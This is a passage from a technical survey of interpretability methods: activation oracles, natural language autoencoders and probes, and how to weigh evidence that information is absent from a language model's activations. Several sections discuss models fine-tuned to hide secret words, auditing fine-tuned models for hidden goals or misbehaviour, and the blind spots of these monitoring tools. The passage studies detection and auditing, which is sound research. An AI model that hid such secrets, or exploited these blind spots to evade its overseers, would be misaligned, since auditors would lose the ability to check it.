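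It is less clear what the probe was reading. According to the appendix, the activation enters the oracle at layer 18, yet the same kind of probe reached about 98% at layer 4, where it was probably reading words the oracle had already written. For example, if the oracle always answers "tree" for the "leaf" copy, a probe can identify the copy from that answer even if the oracle never represented "leaf". So the probe shows that the oracle's answers depended on the hidden word, but not that the oracle represented the word it failed to name. A probe on the token just before the oracle's guess would be a better test.

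To find out where the word was lost, the researchers used a logit lens. This applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary, about 152,000 for this model. At layer 33, with hints from cooperative copies, the original oracle's median rank for the hidden word was between 1 and 3. The same-word oracles ranked "book" at 97, "flag", "wave" and "moon" at around 250, and "leaf" at 8,788. They measured the difference at each layer ℓ as

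Δ_ℓ = log₁₀(rank in the same-word oracle / rank in the original oracle)

A value of 1 means the rank is ten times worse. At layer 33, the two ranks for "leaf" give a value of about 3.5. The difference was small in the early layers, appeared around the middle and grew sharply towards the end. This doesn't prove that the early layers work properly, because the final output step is designed for the last layer and gives unreliable rankings in early ones.

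Training an oracle adds a small update to the weights of each layer. The researchers got more direct evidence by removing these updates from six layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the hidden word for all five oracles.

| Word | Same-word oracle | With the updates in layers 18–23 removed | Original oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
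| flag | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| leaf | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| moon | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| wave | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The repair was almost complete for "flag" and "moon" but partial for the other words. Removing the updates from layers 12 to 17 also helped, but removing them from the first six layers left the oracle unable to answer. These results come from only 20 responses per word, compared with about 300 for the original oracle.

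The intervention changed only the oracle, so it confirms that the oracle was part of the problem. It doesn't show that the middle layers cause the blind spot for a particular word, because the researchers tested each oracle only on its own word. Removing the same updates might also help the "leaf" oracle read "moon", which would mean that the removal undoes the general damage.

An auditor could not have spotted the fault from the oracle's uncertainty. With hints from strict copies, the same-word oracles were slightly less accurate than the original oracle but far more certain of their answers (an average entropy of 0.9 nats versus 3.8).

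The study covers one 8-billion-parameter model, five common words, and secrets that the researchers planted. It doesn't show whether oracles develop similar blind spots for goals or backdoors, or whether NLAs do.

### Three reasons why information may not appear

A researcher can also look for the fault by watching how an explainer changes as it trains. Bazzani and Mossing tested four NLA designs, with three training runs of each, over 500 steps. Every score rose steeply during the first 100 steps, but then the scores followed different patterns. Each pattern suggests a different reason for missing information.

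| Score after step 100 | Tests | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed flat | Age of a blog's author; whether a hint changed the model's answer | The activation doesn't hold the information |
| Peaked, then fell | Period of a book; method for a maths problem | Training doesn't reward the NLA for reporting it |
| Rose for most of training | Secret words; concepts added to the activations | The NLA has not yet learned to report it |

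The right repair depends on why the explanation failed. If the NLA has not learned to report something, longer or better training may be enough. If training doesn't reward reporting the information, more of the same training could make the problem worse, and the researcher has to change the reward. If the activation lacks the information, no change to the NLA will help.

Both reasons can apply at once. An activation might contain a rough indication of an author's age that the NLA includes in its explanation only when doing so helps reconstruction. The curve would then reflect both limits, and its shape would not show how much each contributes.

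### Why a flat curve is ambiguous

Each of the three reasons can produce a flat curve. If training doesn't reward a property, the verbalizer may never report more of it than it did early on. Lek and colleagues use the description "horizontal" to show that even a true and informative statement can earn no reward.

A verbalizer can also get stuck on a property that would earn a reward. For each activation, Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer writes eight descriptions, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If each description mentions the property with probability q, the chance that the group contains some descriptions with it and some without is

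1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

If each description independently has probability q of mentioning the property, the chance that at least one of eight mentions it is 94% when q is 30%, but 8% when q is 1% and only 0.8% when q is 0.1%. If none of the eight mentions it, training can't reinforce mentioning it. The curve may then stay flat even though the activation holds the property and mentioning it would raise the reward.

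The test may have reached its limit because of wrong labels or a weak judge. Two changes in the NLA can also cancel out. For example, it may get better at detecting a property but devote less space to it.

Besides the flat curves, Bazzani and Mossing have the evidence that their improved designs didn't raise these scores either. But all four designs start from the same model and learn by reconstructing layer 24, so they could share a fault. If the early rise was genuine, the activations held at least some of the information, and the flat part of the curve concerns only what was still missing.

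### Why a rising curve is not yet proof

A score can rise because the NLA reads more from the activation or because it gets better at producing text that the judge rewards. In the maths test, the judge sees the problem, the model's answer and the correct answer, and looks for a plausible method in the NLA's description. The NLA gets five attempts at each problem. An NLA that simply mentions more methods would therefore score higher. The later fall in this score is also ambiguous, because the NLA may have stopped reporting real methods or just made fewer lucky guesses.

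One modified NLA, which received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, did better at identifying a book's period. But the longest run its descriptions copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A judge can often date a book from its prose, so the improvement may be due to text inversion. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a major problem at present, based on the NLA's scores on their other tests.

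The rise is more convincing for concepts that the researchers added to the activations. They used 58 concepts and random documents, so the text did not indicate which concept they had added. The main other possibility is that the NLA's explanations began to include these concepts more often whether or not the activations contained them.

A researcher can check for this by running the NLA from before and after the extra training on the right activations and on activations with a different correct answer:

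gain from reading = (right after − right before) − (wrong after − wrong before)

Here "right" is how often the NLA states the property when the activation should contain it, and "wrong" is how often the NLA states it when the activation should not contain it. An NLA that just mentions a word more often raises both rates equally, so its score doesn't improve.

### Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model

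An auditor often receives a fine-tuned version of the model that an NLA was trained on. Torrielli and colleagues point out that training a new verbalizer for each version would cost more than the audit. Results from the secret-word oracles also suggest that retraining can do harm, so it makes sense to try the existing explainer first.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For each model, they used 20 fine-tuned versions that each hid a different word. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

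activation shift = (average of ‖h_new − h_old‖²) / (normal variance of the original model's activations)

Here h_new and h_old come from the same token of the same text and are scaled to the same length. A shift of 1 means fine-tuning changed the activation about as much as activations normally vary between neutral texts.

| Model | Shift, prompts asking for the secret | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
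|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

The NLAs mostly kept working on these lightly fine-tuned models. The exception was Llama, whose activations moved furthest and whose NLA also lost more FVE for a shift of the same size. The Qwen NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had moved too far from the original model after further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

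Measuring the shift and the FVE is therefore an easy first check when an NLA finds nothing in a fine-tuned model. If reconstruction has collapsed, the NLA's failure to find anything is very weak evidence about what the activation contains. But even an NLA with a good FVE may miss what fine-tuning changed. On neutral prompts, the typical shift for Qwen was about 9% of the normal variance. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so it could miss the whole change and still reconstruct the activations as well as usual.

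### Training on activation differences

Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's makes a small change easier to read because it removes whatever the two have in common. Without further training, the NLAs could name the secret word from this difference for most of the fine-tuned models, although some words appeared regardless of the input. For Qwen, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models with other secrets.

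Blasi Núñez and colleagues then continued training the NLAs on these differences. They added a bonus to the usual reward:

reward = −(reconstruction error) + α · m

where m is 1 if the description contains the right word and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. The training data included six secret words and a larger number of word analogies, in which the NLA had to name "queen" from a combination such as king − man + woman. Seven other secret words served to choose the settings, and the final test used another seven.

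On the final test words, the Qwen NLA named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2% for the untrained NLA. It usually named any given wrong word less than 2% of the time, though it began to mention "snow" for several models that were hiding a different word. Most of the improvement therefore remains after comparing right and wrong activations. The target models had not changed, so the untrained NLA must have been failing to report information that the differences contained.

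This doesn't prove that a single activation would have been enough. Only the fine-tuned model has the secret, but an explainer may need to compare that model's activation with the original's to notice it.

The Gemma 3 12B NLA improved much less, from 5.9% to 10.0%. Its secret-word training used the activation at a single token near the start of the prompt, which is the same whatever the user writes. The 840 training examples therefore contained only six different vectors, one for each secret word. Because the training data varied so little, the small improvement is poor evidence that Gemma's activations lack the other words.

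In both models, the extra training didn't help at token positions where the NLA had never named the word beforehand. The researchers had avoided training on such positions because the NLA can't learn from a bonus that none of its descriptions receive.

Their other settings produced a misleading rise. With α at 0.5, nearly all of the Qwen NLA's descriptions came to mention secrets, hints or guessing games, at almost every token position. These mentions would count as correct because all of the target models were playing such a game. But the researchers concluded that the NLA was describing the game regardless of its input, and it showed little lasting improvement in naming the actual words.

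Training on secret-keeping models made Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles worse and this NLA better. The studies differ in many ways, but the reward may explain much of the contrast. The same-word oracles were always trained on the same secret, and training probably didn't push them to name it. The NLA was trained on six different secrets and received a bonus for naming the right one.

### Fixable in principle and fixable in practice

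If a probe recovers a property that an explainer misses, a researcher can always make a crude repair by adding the probe's answer to the explainer's output. But this doesn't help with properties that nobody thought to label, and finding those is the main reason to use an NLA instead of a probe. A repair is more valuable if it also works for properties that were not in its training data.

Training on activation differences passes a limited version of this test, since it improved the results for new secret words. But the researchers needed to know the training words to award the bonus, and every model tested played the same game. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such labels, and we don't know whether an NLA trained on secret words would be any better at finding that goal.

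Blasi Núñez and colleagues also applied the original NLA, without the extra training, to three models that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Training on such advice can make a model behave badly in general. An automated auditor had to work out what the fine-tuning had done. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method that combines simpler readings of the differences. When it could question the models but had none of these tools, it scored 1.80.

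Some of the NLA's shortfall came from the auditor. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with a label for the text's genre and format, such as a blog article, and mentioned the financial advice only in passing. The auditor treated the recurring labels as the main finding. In those cases, better instructions for the auditor might help more than training the NLA further.

Some repairs require a different objective. Šekrst and Geld note that reconstruction alone does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Lek and colleagues found that one kind of true statement earns no reward. Longer training would not teach the explainer to make such statements, and a researcher who tried nothing else might wrongly conclude that the activation lacked the information.

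The cost of training is another obstacle. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could afford to train only the two smallest NLAs, so they don't know whether the same method would work for Llama, where the original NLA had the most trouble. Smaller repairs can take little compute. Each of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles took about 18 hours to train on a single GPU.

A failed or impractical repair doesn't weaken earlier evidence of a bottleneck. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, linear probes did better than Slava Chalnev's describing model. That result remains evidence of a bottleneck even if no one ever improves the model. Someone who relies on that model alone can't get the missing information, just as if the activation didn't contain it, but a different explainer could still recover it.

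## Judge a claim that the information is absent

One valid success is enough to show that an activation contains the information, but several failed explainers and repairs don't prove that it is absent, because a decoder nobody has tried might recover it. The strongest support for a claim of absence is an argument from the model's structure that holds for every possible decoder. The next strongest is a proof for a stated class of decoders, such as all linear ones. The weakest, and the most common, is a list of decoders that failed.

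### What the model's structure rules out

In a left-to-right model, the activation at token t depends only on the weights and on the tokens up to t:

A_t = F(x₁, …, x_t; weights)

If a property Y is independent of everything on the right-hand side, the data processing inequality gives I(Y; A_t) = 0. Suppose a researcher flips a coin after the model has processed token 40 and adds "heads" or "tails" as token 41. No decoder, however large, can predict the coin from the activation at token 40 better than chance. If one appears to, the test is leaking information about the coin.

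The structure rules out only information that can't be predicted from the weights and the earlier text. An activation may therefore still contain information about a predictable later token, such as the rhyme "rabbit" that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned at the line break.

The model's own random choices are a common case. Suppose a model chooses at random between answer A, with probability 0.7, and answer B, with probability 0.3. The activation may determine these probabilities exactly, but even a perfect decoder will predict the chosen answer only 70% of the time. An explainer that predicts individual answers with 68% accuracy is therefore close to that limit.

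Filtering the data can invalidate this kind of argument. Suppose the researcher keeps only the transcripts in which the model later complains about the coin, and the model complains to polite users only after tails. In those transcripts, politeness predicts tails, so an activation from before the flip can predict tails too if it encodes politeness.

An activation's layer also limits what information it can hold. At layer 0 the activation represents a single token, so it holds nothing about the rest of the text. If each attention layer can reach back at most w tokens, the activation after ℓ layers can reflect at most the previous ℓ·w tokens. If w is 1,000, an activation at layer 10 holds nothing about a sentence 12,000 tokens earlier.

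### Proofs for linear decoders

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear decoder can beat the best constant guess, and that the converse also holds. The proof covers decoders of the form b + Wx and any loss that is convex in the decoder's output, such as the log loss used for most probes.

One half of the proof takes three steps:

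1. Take any linear decoder and the activations from one class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at the decoder's average output.
2. Because the decoder is linear, its average output equals its output for the class's mean activation.
3. If all classes have the same mean, this output is the same for every class, so the decoder does no better than a constant guess.

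For the other half, suppose that no linear decoder has a lower log loss than a constant guess. Then the slope of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero at the constant guess, so the class means must be equal. In the XOR example, both classes have the mean (½, ½), so by the theorem the usable information is zero.

The paper also gives a method for making the means equal. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that covary with the property, and undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that make the means equal, this one makes the smallest average squared change. Applying it rules out every linear probe, which no number of failed probes could do.

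The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear decoders, and the model's own later layers are nonlinear. The researchers therefore applied the erasure at every layer in turn to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech.

The guarantee also depends on the score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUC when the class means are equal. For example, suppose every activation in class A has the value 0 along some direction. In class B, three quarters have the value 1 and one quarter have −3, so the mean is also 0. A randomly chosen member of B has a higher value than a member of A three times out of four, so the AUC is 0.75.

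The paper also distinguishes a guarantee for the whole dataset from one within each group of cases. Along some direction, a model's activations might be higher for doctors than for other users in conversations about medicine, and lower by the same amount in conversations about law. The overall means for doctors and other users would be equal, but a linear probe would distinguish them well within either topic. An auditor who examines only medical conversations could not rely on the overall guarantee.

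Researchers can apply the theorem to unedited activations by comparing class means. A small difference between the means doesn't show that a linear probe will fail, because if two classes differ by only 0.001 along a direction in which nothing else varies, a linear probe can separate them perfectly. The difference has to be small compared with the spread in the same direction, and researchers have to estimate both from a limited sample.

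### Limits on explanations of inputs

Some proofs do cover every explainer, but for a different kind of explanation. Many methods explain a classifier's decision by selecting part of the input, such as a few words of a review or a fragment of a molecule. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) calls such a part sufficient if every input that contains it gets the same label.

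Sometimes no part of an input is sufficient to explain its label. The text "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole text "great" is not a sufficient explanation of its label. Weinbauer and colleagues call an input like this a co-bound, and prove that an explainer can give sufficient explanations for every input exactly when there are no co-bounds.

They also limit how often an explanation can be right. For an input x, let B be the share of all inputs that contain the whole of x but have a different label. Those inputs also contain every part of x. If an explanation of x occurs in a share E of all inputs, the share of these with the right label is at most

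1 − B/E ≤ 1 − B

because E cannot exceed 1. In PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,066 proteins represented as graphs, one protein has a limit of 58%. In MUTAG, a dataset of 183 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the lowest limit is 73%. These are the worst cases in each dataset, and most inputs have higher limits. An explainer that reaches 57% on that one protein is nearly as good as any explainer of this kind can be.

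The percentages don't transfer to activations. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that sufficient explanations always exist when all inputs have the same size, because no input can then contain a different one. Activations from one layer are vectors of the same length, so none can contain a different one. The percentages also don't transfer because an NLA description isn't part of the activation.

The underlying argument does transfer. If two cases give an explainer the same evidence but require different answers, the explainer must get at least one wrong. A researcher could group activations that are too close to distinguish at a stated noise level. The best possible accuracy is then the share of the most common answer in each group, averaged across groups. The noise level is essential because the injectivity theorem implies that different prompts almost never give exactly the same activation.

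Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, derive another limit that holds for every explainer. They study methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide random parts of an input, observe how the model's output changes, and infer which parts matter. If k of d features matter, identifying them takes

H(S) = log₂ (number of ways to choose k features from d)

bits. Each query provides at most C bits. If T queries have to supply more than T·C bits, the chance of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever method the explainer uses. Below that threshold, reliable recovery is possible.

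In their experiment, 2 of 12 features matter. There are 66 possible pairs, so H(S) is about 6.04 bits. The features' weights have a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a query provides at most

½ log₂(1 + 2/0.01) ≈ 3.8 bits

One query therefore can't be enough. The real threshold is higher, because much of the information from a query is about the size of the weights rather than which features matter. A decoder that tried all 66 pairs began to succeed close to the estimated threshold, while standard regression methods, which resemble LIME and KernelSHAP, needed more queries. Between those two query counts, the data contained enough information but the regression methods still failed, which is an explainer bottleneck.

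Karakaya and Ercetin also divided a photograph into more and more segments while keeping the number of queries at 300. The explanations got worse as the number of segments approached 300. They attribute this to the information limit, but their decoder was a linear regression, which is unreliable when there are about as many unknowns as observations. A better decoder might have worked with more segments.

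An activation explainer reads the vector directly, so it doesn't face this limit on queries. But the bound shows that a general proof of absence for activations would need the amount of information required, a limit on the amount available, and a model of the noise. Without noise, the formula gives an unlimited number of bits for one query, so it couldn't be used to prove absence.

### Give failed decoders a positive control

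Without a proof that the information is absent, researchers have to rely on failed attempts to decode it. These failures are stronger evidence if the decoder would probably have succeeded had the information been there. Researchers can estimate how likely that was with a positive control, in which they plant information in the activation and check whether the decoder finds it.

The test by Bazzani and Mossing in which NLAs had to report concepts added to the activations can serve as one. For each concept, they computed a direction v of length 1 from 64 pairs of passages and added it at every position in layer 12:

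h ← h + α · m · v

Here m is the median length of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. They left out one concept, xylophones, because adding its direction did not make the model talk about them. Without this check, a decoder could be marked wrong for missing a concept that the researcher had failed to plant.

The usual setting, α = 1, adds a vector as long as a typical activation. A decoder that detects such a large change might miss a natural property that accounts for a thousandth of the variance. A useful control therefore lowers α until the decoder starts to fail, which shows how weak a signal it can detect. The planted information should also resemble the supposedly absent information in form, since a decoder that recognises an added concept may not recognise a relationship between two concepts.

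The judge needs a control too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood gave a language model pairs of NLA descriptions and asked which one came from a run where outside influence had changed the target model's answer. The judge did well when Sood added a sentence naming the influence. Sood then added a unique word to every description from a run with a changed answer, and only to those. A judge that used this word would always be right, but the judge was right in only 43.0% of cases for a Qwen model and 70.5% for a Gemma model, so Sood stopped using it. The control was harsh, though, because the word had no connection to the question and the judge was not told which group it marked.

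### How much several failures prove

Suppose absence and presence are equally likely at first. A decoder finds the property 60% of the time if it is present, and never reports it if it is absent. After one failure, the probability of absence is

1 / (1 + 0.4) = 71%

If three decoders fail for independent reasons, the chance of this happening with the property present is 0.4³ = 0.064, and the probability of absence is

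1 / (1 + 0.064) = 94%

But if all three failures share one cause, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 71%.

| Chance of success if present | Three independent failures | Three failures with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 71% |
| 30% | 74% | 59% |
| 10% | 58% | 53% |

When decoders can fail for the same reason, repeated failures can raise the probability of absence only up to a limit. Suppose a property is equally likely to be present or absent at the start, and there is a 20% chance that, if present, it takes a form that none of the decoders can read. Then even a thousand failures leave the probability of absence at no more than 1/1.2, or 83%.

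Different decoders can fail for the same reason, such as reading the same unsuitable token, learning from the same wrong labels, or relying on the same judge. Activation oracles and NLA verbalizers usually begin as copies of the target model, so they may have the same trouble putting something into words. Bazzani and Mossing's 12 NLAs shared a starting model and a target layer, so their flat scores are much weaker evidence that the information is absent than 12 independent failures would be.

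### Explainers that did not help predict prompt edits

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest recent set of failures. It tests whether explainers help someone predict how an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Adam Karvonen also led the original work on activation oracles.

Its method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds test cases automatically:

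1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers.
3. An agent edits the prompt in various ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

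Each test case is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. True claims come from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims from edits that changed it by at most 15, so sampling noise should cause few wrong labels. Another language model, the predictor, reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table shows the predictors' AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

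| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B as the target model. More consultations or more token positions didn't help, nor did giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts.

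The result could mean that activations hold little information about what the model would do with a different prompt, plausibly because a model has no obvious need to work out how it would answer a prompt it hasn't received. But Karvonen and colleagues report no probe trained to predict the effects of edits from activations, and they say the best achievable score is unknown. Apart from random sampling, the effect of an edit depends only on the prompt, the edit and the weights. By the injectivity theorem, someone with the last activation and the weights could in principle recover the prompt, make the edit and run the model. The researchers didn't allow the predictors to run such experiments, so the result concerns only what more limited decoders can extract.

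An additional experiment comes closer to testing this reading. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits, each on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. If a model could draw on its own internal state, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data, but the experiment found no such advantage. Li, Guo and colleagues had found one with the same two models in a narrower test, where the edit removed a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it may appear on the broader task only with more training data.

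Another reading is that the activations contain the information but the tools' descriptions don't state causal relations. The evidence for this reading is more direct. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a judge found a description that explicitly connected the two for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). When the judge read the descriptions of every token, the figure was still 1.2%.

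Training may not reward such statements. Sood added a sentence to NLA descriptions saying either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that it had not. The true sentence improved reconstruction no more than the false one. That would explain why verbalizers leave out the opinion's influence, although the reconstructors may be unable to use sentences unlike those in their training data.

The predictors then tended to treat a missing connection as evidence that none existed. When Opus 4.8 changed its answer after consulting the NLA, it moved towards "no effect" over 80% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, Gemma had to write a script from the title "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a story about the actor donating to charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the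 charity theme. The NLA's description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and the predictor lowered its estimated probability that the word mattered from 34% to 20%.

The same inference can also lead to a correct prediction. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The NLA descriptions never mentioned this limitation, and the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must generate replies would change nothing. Without knowing how often the NLA reports such facts when the model represents them, we can't tell whether this was good reasoning or luck.

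The tools may also have mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Descriptions that hinted at the right connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding this information to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001. The researchers also looked at four earlier cases where an NLA had helped to explain a behaviour, including the planned rhyme with "rabbit". They described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked older Claude models to guess the cause. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. The people who wrote these descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guesses easier.

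This redundancy doesn't explain why the tools failed to correct the predictor's remaining mistakes. In a version with a reasoning model, the tools also didn't help with the 933 claims for which the transcript alone left the predictor unsure. Those claims may depend on information that is hard to extract from activations, or that the tools don't report.

The failures of the three tools are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent failures would be. The tools read activations from the same models, and Karvonen and colleagues tested them on the same claims with the same predictors. Using three different predictors makes it less likely that a weakness in one of them caused the result. Similar tools have found secrets that researchers had trained into a model, but this is a poor positive control for causal relations, because a secret word stands out by appearing nowhere in the prompt.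 Here, the transcript contains both the cause and the behaviour, and only the connection is missing. There is no estimate of how often the tools would report a connection that an activation contained, so there is no good reason to use 60% in the calculation, and the true figure may be closer to 10%. Jakkli and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the failures of activation oracles, blaming the oracles' training.

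In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues also describe the limits of their result. Most of the behaviours they studied were simple mistakes or odd choices, while safety evaluations often concern what a model believed, such as whether it knew that it was hiding something. A tool might do better at identifying beliefs. But they note that such a finding often implies that the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else, and they recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive.

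### Did a hint change the answer?

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the absence of the information may explain two flat scores. For the test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, their evidence is that their own NLAs and the tools in the CHIVE study failed to decode the information. These failures are not fully independent, because the CHIVE study's tests on Qwen3-8B used an NLA that Marco Bazzani trained. Bazzani and Mossing did not train a probe.

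The design of the test suggests that the activation itself sometimes lacks part of the information. The hint is a mark beside a wrong option, and the NLA reads the activation at that mark. If the right option comes later in the list, the model hasn't processed it yet. Unless the question makes that option predictable, the activation can't reflect its text, which partly determines whether the model would choose it without the hint. An activation just before the answer wouldn't have this problem.

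When the marked option comes last, the activation comes after all the relevant parts of the question. The injectivity argument then applies as it did to prompt edits, so the activation contains the information in Shannon's sense. Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion can therefore hold only for decoders of limited power.

Sood did train probes on a similar question. The target models answered each opinion question twice, once normally and once under an influence such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted a model as swayed if its answer changed to the suggested option. Linear probes read the same activations as the NLAs, and a simple classifier checked the NLAs' descriptions for telling words. No question appeared in both the training and test data.

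| Influence on the Qwen model | Probe on activation | Words in description | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most people chose | 0.859 | 0.577 | 0.579 |
| Opinion of a described person | 0.683 | 0.601 | 0.616 |

All scores are AUCs. Sood concludes that the activations contain information about whether the influence changed the answer, and that the NLA leaves this information out. The first row is strong evidence that the activations contain something useful for this prediction that the word classifier couldn't find in the descriptions. In the second row, the probe's advantage is small.

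The probe may have succeeded without any information about the counterfactual. A swayed model always gives the suggested answer, while many unswayed models give a different one. A decoder that only detects whether the answer matches the suggestion would therefore do well. If a quarter of the unswayed answers also match, its AUC would be

0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.875

which is slightly higher than the probe's score. Sood checked whether the answer alone predicted the label, but not whether the match between answer and suggestion did. A better test would include only cases where the model gave the suggested answer, and ask the probe whether it would have given that answer anyway.

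Bazzani and Mossing's data could support such a test. It includes 438 cases where the hint changed the model's answer and 438, matched for difficulty, where the model gave the same wrong answer without the hint. If a probe reading the activation just before the answer succeeded on new questions, that would be good evidence that the information is present at that token. A failure would be harder to interpret, because 876 examples may be too few. The researcher could add artificial signals of different strengths to one group's activations and find the weakest one that the probe detects with the same number of examples. A failure on the original activations would then rule out linear signals stronger than that.

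### Can the activation reveal the author's age?

The other flat score concerns the age group of a blog's author (10 to 19, 20 to 29, or 30 and over). Bazzani and Mossing didn't train a probe here either, and relied partly on Claude Opus 4.8's difficulty inferring age from the text.

It is more plausible that an activation lacks information about an author's age than about the effect of a hint, because the prompt and the weights don't determine the author's age. A 19-year-old and a 25-year-old could write the same post, and the model would produce the same activations for both. Injectivity doesn't help here. If 60% of the authors who might have written a post are in one age group, no decoder can average more than 60% accuracy on that post, even if it recovers every word.

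The size of this limit is unknown. To show that the NLA had reached it, a researcher would need an upper bound on what anyone could infer from the text up to the positions the NLA read. A weak score from Opus 4.8 doesn't provide that bound, because Opus 4.8 is also only one decoder and may have missed something.
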